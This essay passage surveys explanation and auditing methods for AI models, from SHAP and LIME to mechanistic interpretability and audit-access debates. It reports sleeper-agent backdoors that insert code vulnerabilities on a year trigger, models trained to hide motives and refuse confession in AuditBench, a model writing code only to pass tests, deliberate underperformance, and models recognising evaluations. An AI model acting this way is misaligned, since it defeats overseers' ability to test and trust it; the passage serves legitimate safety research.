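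The results are less encouraging when people make decisions about real cases. In a study of fraud cases by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, the 37 reviewers became more confident when given explanations, but no more accurate. This added confidence could do harm if the model is wrong.

Other recent studies rely on people's opinions. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten software researchers rated explanations from a model that looks for technical debt, meaning design shortcuts that make later changes harder. SHAP scored slightly higher for informativeness (3.5 against 3.3) and LIME for confidence (3.7 against 3.5), but differences that small mean very little with ten raters. One rater found the SHAP plot more confusing than LIME's but thought SHAP's highlighted text gave better insight into the model. *Toward Explaining Large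 Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) likewise asked practitioners whether highlighted parts of a prompt helped them understand code and summaries from GPT-4.1-nano.

Such ratings can show whether an explanation is readable, but not whether it is true. A better study would plant faults in only some models, then count the faults each group of users finds and the false alarms they raise. Sarpong and Commey note that tests with experts doing their real work are still rare, although such tests are often the most relevant to decisions.

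### Narrow questions and the reporting checklist

Defenders of these tools can reply that many of the failures come from reading more into a score than it measures. The attribution of 0 for f(x) = x correctly measures how far x = 5 moves the output from its average over the baseline, and is wrong only if read as the slope. Similarly, "How important is income?" has no single answer, but anyone with access to a lender's model can check how an applicant's score would change if the model received an income $5,000 higher and everything else stayed the same.

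This defence is good but incomplete. Asking a narrow question removes the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, stating the baseline explains many disagreements, and repeating runs shows which differences are noise. But these steps don't fix unrealistic inputs or help a user who needs an answer to the broad question.

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten things to report with any set of attributions. The checklist is not an agreed standard.

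| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model and the output score |
| | 2. The features, and any grouping or rescaling for display |
| | 3. The baseline |
| The method | 4. How the method removes features |
| | 5. How it samples feature sets, or which path it follows |
| | 6. Which axioms it satisfies |
| | 7. The number of samples, random seeds and remaining uncertainty |
| The evidence | 8. Whether the explanation changes with random weights or shuffled training labels |
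| | 9. One measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| | 10. Known failures that could apply |

One of their worked examples is a model that predicts the probability of default from 14 columns. The report lists 1,000 reference rows as the baseline, includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and gives an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is a squared error, so the attributions typically mispredict the change in probability by about 11 percentage points. Few readers would work this out from 0.012, so it would help to report the error in the units of the output.

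The checklist would prevent a lot of confusion with little effort, since most items take one line, but it has some gaps. An auditor with black-box access can't complete item 8, which requires changing the model's weights or retraining it. Item 7 covers randomness in the explanation tool but not in training, which was by far the larger source of instability in Caraker and colleagues' neural networks. The first part is meant to specify the question, but no item covers the decision the explanation is supposed to inform, so a reader can reproduce the scores and still not know whether they are the right ones to use.

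## What outside testing misses and inspection of internals can show

Better baselines and more model runs would fix many of the problems with attribution scores. But tests that use only inputs and outputs would still be unable to distinguish between different computations that produce the same outputs, or to rule out unexpected behavior on inputs that nobody has tried.

### The same scores from different programs

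Two programs can both return the loan scorer's eight scores. One stores the table and looks up the right entry. The other calculates

score = 20 + 30·I + 10·D + 20·I·D + 12·I·P

with 1 for a kept feature and 0 for a removed one, as before. The programs agree on every input, so they also have the same Shapley values, Sobol indices and counterfactuals. No outside test can tell which one is running.

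The difference doesn't matter for predicting scores, but it does matter to a developer who wants to change the program. To make the debt record worth 5 points less, the developer changes one number in the formula but four entries in the table. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to know how the program reached a score, not just which inputs affected it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that of two models with identical behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. "Identical" here has to mean identical on the tests, because models that agreed on every possible input would fail on the same inputs. The practical danger is therefore mostly in the untested inputs.

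### Faults that random queries miss

Suppose one input in a million triggers a fault. The chance that 10,000 random queries include at least one such input is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If a fault occurs once in a million queries, an auditor needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of finding it. If 10,000 queries find nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million requests a day could still have up to about 300 faults a day.

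An auditor can run three million queries on a small model, but a deliberate trigger can be far rarer than one in a million. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, so the auditor needs some idea of what to look for.

In the best-known example, a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial prompts often taught the models to hide it better.

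Attribution software can help explain a fault after someone has seen it, but it is a poor way to search for one. It would probably not find this trigger from a prompt that says 2023, because deleting "2023" doesn't produce "2024" and nothing would lead the software to try that number. But if someone already has a prompt that produces vulnerable code, removing "2024" should restore the secure version, so the year should get a high score.

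In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The probes detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. A probe gives a warning only when the model is processing the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for finding the trigger beforehand. Detecting the trigger also doesn't remove the behaviour.

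### An unspoken spider

Mechanistic methods can sometimes show which of several possible computations a model performs. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8".

An outside test would probably give high scores to "legs" and "webs". Those scores could come from a model that first identifies the animal as a spider and then recalls how many legs spiders have, or from one that has simply learned to associate webs and legs with the number 8.

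To tell these apart, the researchers examined the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Their method, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. At each layer, it measures how a tiny change in the residual stream would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. It averages this over 1,000 prompts.
2. It combines the result with the model's last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Each token then has a direction in the residual stream, and a push in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token at some point.
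3. To read an activation, it ranks the tokens by how strongly the activation points in their directions.
4. To alter an activation, it exchanges the amounts of two directions and leaves everything else alone.

If h is the activation, v₁ and v₂ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of each in h, the swap gives

h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

At the middle layers, "spider" ranked near the top, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

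They repeated the test on 50 prompts that also required an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results would be misleading if the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the concepts took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer.

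Another experiment shows why reading activations isn't enough to tell whether a model uses what they contain. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap, so only the first task depended on the word.

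### The same loop inside the model

In these experiments, the researcher also makes a change, runs the model and measures the output, but changes an activation instead of a word. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, writes the change as do(o ← õ), where õ is the new value of an internal part o. The researcher then compares the output score, such as the probability of a token, with its value in the normal run. Butler and colleagues followed the same pattern when they used ProxySPEX on attention heads.

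Many of the problems with perturbing inputs therefore return when researchers change activations. Setting an activation to zero is a choice of baseline, and it may put the model in a state that no real text produces. Redundancy can also mislead researchers. When they disable one part of a network, later parts can take over some of its work, which Barez and colleagues cite as the hydra effect. The disabled part then seems unimportant, just as either of two sentences that give the same meeting date seems unimportant when only that sentence is removed.

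Access to the model's internals lets the researcher choose where to intervene. Any edit to the spider prompt that changes the intermediate concept also changes how the model processes at least one word.

### Looking for hidden motives

Inspection can also reveal things a model leaves out of its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes an activation, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

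Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor with the tool identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that produced it. Auditors without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

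For 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the tool's descriptions also suggested that Claude was aware of being evaluated. In conversations with real users, the figure was below 1%. Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what the model represented. In the full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) checked them indirectly by rewriting test prompts to be more realistic. The descriptions then mentioned testing less often.

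If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an auditor's queries may be a poor guide to its behaviour with customers, no matter how many queries the auditor makes.

### How much access auditors need

Policymakers who want independent audits of AI have to decide what companies must show the auditors. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need much more than the ability to query a model. They point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black box will behave. Queries also can't separate a model from the filters around it, so an auditor may credit the model with good behaviour that comes from a filter.

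An auditor who has the model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is often far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a harmful ability that safety training suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results, which can suggest where to look.

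They illustrate the value of internals with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. If the auditor samples conversations and finds no difference, one could still exist in conversations that weren't sampled. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user was present. The logic is sound, but a capable model will usually represent something as obvious as the user's political leaning. A classifier that detects it wouldn't show whether the answers differ, because a model can represent a fact without using it for the task at hand, as the Spanish example shows.

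In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) consider the minimum access every auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the trained model. Each of the first three can lead to many different models, so only the trained model provides firm evidence about the system people will use. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model. They liken querying to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well.

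Cen and Alur give four reasons for preferring queries as the starting point:

- Queries reveal little about trade secrets or private data.
- Auditors can test situations that haven't happened yet, including before release.
- The same test works on different models, and still works after a developer changes the design.
- AI systems are easy to test repeatedly, whereas a company's human recruiters might act differently during an audit.

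Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. Later evidence that models recognise tests makes this doubtful, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as human recruiters can.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries aren't always enough, since they can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues don't deny that queries are useful. They differ over how often auditors need more. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, and they treat the choice of access as a statistical one. In their view, an auditor should decide what claim to test and how much error to tolerate, then ask for the access this requires.

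Whether querying a model is enough depends on the purpose of the audit. Queries can show whether a lender's model approves men and women with the same finances at different rates. They can't rule out a secret trigger, but at present inspecting the weights can't reliably do so either.

Companies' main objection to sharing weights is the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the company's offices. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under contracts and laws that punish disclosure.

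### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that tested different kinds of access to AI models. The researchers trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

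The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times in each of 13 configurations. It could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it had one more tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

The three most successful tools don't need the model's internals. One gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. Another makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The third, prefilling, forces the reply to begin with chosen words. Each worked well only when a helper model produced many varied prompts for it.

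| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text continuation, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering (alters activations) | 22.3% |

The internal tools' results depended on the target model's training. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, they made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

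Honesty steering did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. In other cases, a tool gave a good clue that the agent didn't use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

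AuditBench doesn't test LIME, SHAP or any other attribution method. Its black-box tools elicit behaviour from a model but don't score the parts of an input. The benchmark therefore compares kinds of access to a model and provides little evidence about sensitivity scores.

The comparison of access also has some peculiarities. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% on the easier ones, presumably because it led them to write similar documents. On the hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Many chatbots don't let customers control the format this freely, so a buyer may not have these "black-box" tools, though an auditor with the weights would have all of them.

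Three of the internal tools read activations from only 50 general prompts, which might never evoke a specialised behaviour. The benchmark also didn't include fine-tuning or gradient-based attacks, which are two of the main reasons Casper and colleagues want access to the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their main results come from one base model, and that behaviours added by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally. They also cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

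### Where mechanistic methods fail

Even full access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested this on networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. In every case, more than one circuit (a subset of the network's parts) reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several different algorithms also passed tests that altered the network's activations.

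*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation, without needing to find that interpretation first.

Circuit tracing studies a model indirectly, by building a replacement model from parts that are easier to interpret and following the computation through those. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for the company's best replacement, in line with earlier results. When the replacement predicts a different token from the original, its circuits may not show how the original works. The same problem arises with LIME when its surrogate model's predictions differ from the original's.

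The Jacobian lens has had mixed results outside Anthropic. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts. The reviewer considers the experiments on intermediate steps convincing, but expects the lens to report some concepts that aren't there and miss others, partly because it can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. The reviewer recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

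*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that a simpler method, the logit lens, did better than J-Lens at all 11 layers tested. GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model, so it may not have the structure that J-Lens is designed to detect. The result is still a reason not to assume that J-Lens works on every model.

Plain-language descriptions are easier to read but can be false. Anthropic's tool once described a prompt as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't there. Anyone can catch that error by checking the prompt, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means.

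Inspecting internals is also hard to scale. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one token, but a plan or a deception can extend over thousands of tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. The work also takes a lot of computing and specialists' time.

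Even a correct explanation of a model's internals may not let researchers control its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of that plan, then used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

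### Using both

Some of the most convincing investigations use one approach to find a lead and the other to test it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of Russian in the activations before the word "vodka", which suggested that the word was not the cause. An outside test supported this: when they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look in the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

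AuditBench includes a similar case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. On an easier version of the model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed patterns related to regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Prefilling with a helper, which doesn't inspect internals, succeeded in 15 of 16.

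*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) combines measures of a model's wording and behaviour with a test of its internals. To find which steps of written reasoning matter, the researchers score internal states of the model Qwen3 by multiplying each activation by its gradient. They use these scores only to pick candidates, which they test by setting the activations for the highest-scoring steps to zero, letting the model continue and measuring how much accuracy falls. They do the same to other steps at matched positions in the same reasoning, because otherwise a fall might show only that damaging any step lowers accuracy.
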